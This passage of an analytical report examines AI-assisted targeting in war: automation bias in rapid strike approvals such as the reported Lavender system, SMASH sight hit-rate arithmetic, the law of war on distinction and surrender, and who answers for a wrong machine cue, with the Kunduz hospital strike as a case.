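Critics argue that fast and frequent requests turn approval into a habit. The best-known wartime account concerns bombing rather than rifles. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli intelligence personnel often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender before authorising a strike. His unnamed sources said they mainly checked that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the sources were right, a person approved each strike but exercised little judgement.

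Automation bias can grow as the machine improves. If its proposals are right 99 times in 100, a soldier who never checks them will also be right 99 times in 100, so experience will give him little reason to start checking. Over 1,000 approvals, he will still attack ten wrong people. An army might accept that if the total number of mistakes fell, but it should then stop describing the soldier's approval as a safeguard.

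The soldier may also take the blame for mistakes he had little chance to prevent. This protects the designers and commanders who arranged the work. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

### Mistakes without the machine

One argument for the aids is that soldiers often make mistakes without them. In Kogler's study, soldiers without an identifier shot at a third of the friendly targets, even through clear goggles, and in Formica and Myers's exercise most rounds missed the targets' vital areas. An aid that sometimes misleads soldiers could still reduce their mistakes overall, as Kogler's imperfect identifier did.

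Release control may also reduce stray shots. If 80 per cent of rounds hit with SMASH and 20 per cent without it, as Smart Shooter's chart suggests for first rounds, a soldier who fires until he hits will miss an average of 0.25 times with the sight and four times without it. In a crowded street, this reduction could matter more to bystanders than any text on the soldier's display.

But accurate shooting makes a mistaken decision more dangerous. Suppose soldiers decide to shoot 100 people, ten of them by mistake, and fire one round at each. With ordinary sights they would hit two of the ten and send 80 rounds astray, while with SMASH they would hit eight and send 20 astray. SMASH would reduce the number of people wrongly hit only if more than one in ten stray rounds struck a bystander.

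If the soldiers instead keep firing until they hit, they hit all ten mistaken targets with either sight, and SMASH is clearly better because it produces far fewer stray rounds. The comparison therefore depends largely on whether soldiers use a miss as a chance to look again, which the published hit rates don't show.

Defenders also point out that a second approval adds a check that a lone rifleman never had, but this check adds little if both people are looking at the same picture.

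### Distinction and precautions

The law of war allows a soldier to use a cue but limits what he may do based on it. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and not to attack civilians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities. When in doubt about whether someone is a civilian, soldiers must treat him as one. Britain, the Netherlands and Australia have joined the treaty. The United States and Israel have not, although both accept the basic duty of distinction. Since 2023 the Pentagon has also instructed its forces, in its law of war manual, to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

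A soldier cannot take "unknown" on an identifier to mean "enemy". A box that the software draws around a person also doesn't establish that he is a lawful target, unless the soldier has good reason to believe that the software can make that judgement in the current conditions.

The treaty also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A separate rule protects anyone who clearly surrenders. Under that rule, a soldier holding a SMASH trigger has to let go when the target raises his hands, if there is still time to stop the shot.

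Fewer checks are feasible for a soldier under fire than for one watching from cover. An aid can make more checks feasible. If the display shows where friendly soldiers are, a soldier with a few seconds to spare has less excuse for not looking. The aid can also take attention away from other checks. In the robot-gunnery experiments, participants noticed fewer civilians when they had perfectly accurate alerts about enemies. A commander who knew of such an effect would have to consider it before sending soldiers into a busy street with the alerts switched on.

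### Who answers for a wrong cue

Suppose a sight marks a farmer as a threat and a soldier kills him. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, so a soldier who honestly believed the farmer was a fighter would usually not be guilty. He might still face punishment under his own country's law if he had been careless, for instance by ignoring a shovel in plain view. He would be much harder to fault if the mark was all he had to go on, he had no time to check it, and he was under orders to act on it.

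Responsibility may then move up the chain of command. A commander could be at fault for using an aid he knew to be unreliable, or for setting area rules that allowed attacks without a proper check. The directive also requires appropriate care from people who authorise or direct the use of these weapons, as well as those who operate them. The manufacturer might be responsible for a hidden fault, but American law gives military contractors considerable protection when they build to government specifications. The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual has committed a crime, though this doesn't guarantee that the farmer's family will receive anything.

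An American air attack in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 shows how a wrong cue can leave nobody criminally responsible. Ground forces had sent a gunship's crew the position and description of a building they believed the Taliban held. The aircraft's targeting system pointed to an open field instead, so the crew looked for a large building nearby that fitted the description. They chose a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and the attack killed 42 people. The US military concluded that it was not a war crime because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. It disciplined 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges.

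Investigators could reconstruct much of that attack because the crew and the ground forces had talked to each other. A silent exchange of marks could leave much less evidence, and without a record of it, an investigator may be able to establish only who was holding the rifle. The Senate committee's draft would require autonomous weapon systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a central collection of failures and near misses. For a networked sight, a useful record would show who or what made each mark, what the soldier's display contained, when he pulled the trigger, and when the rifle fired.
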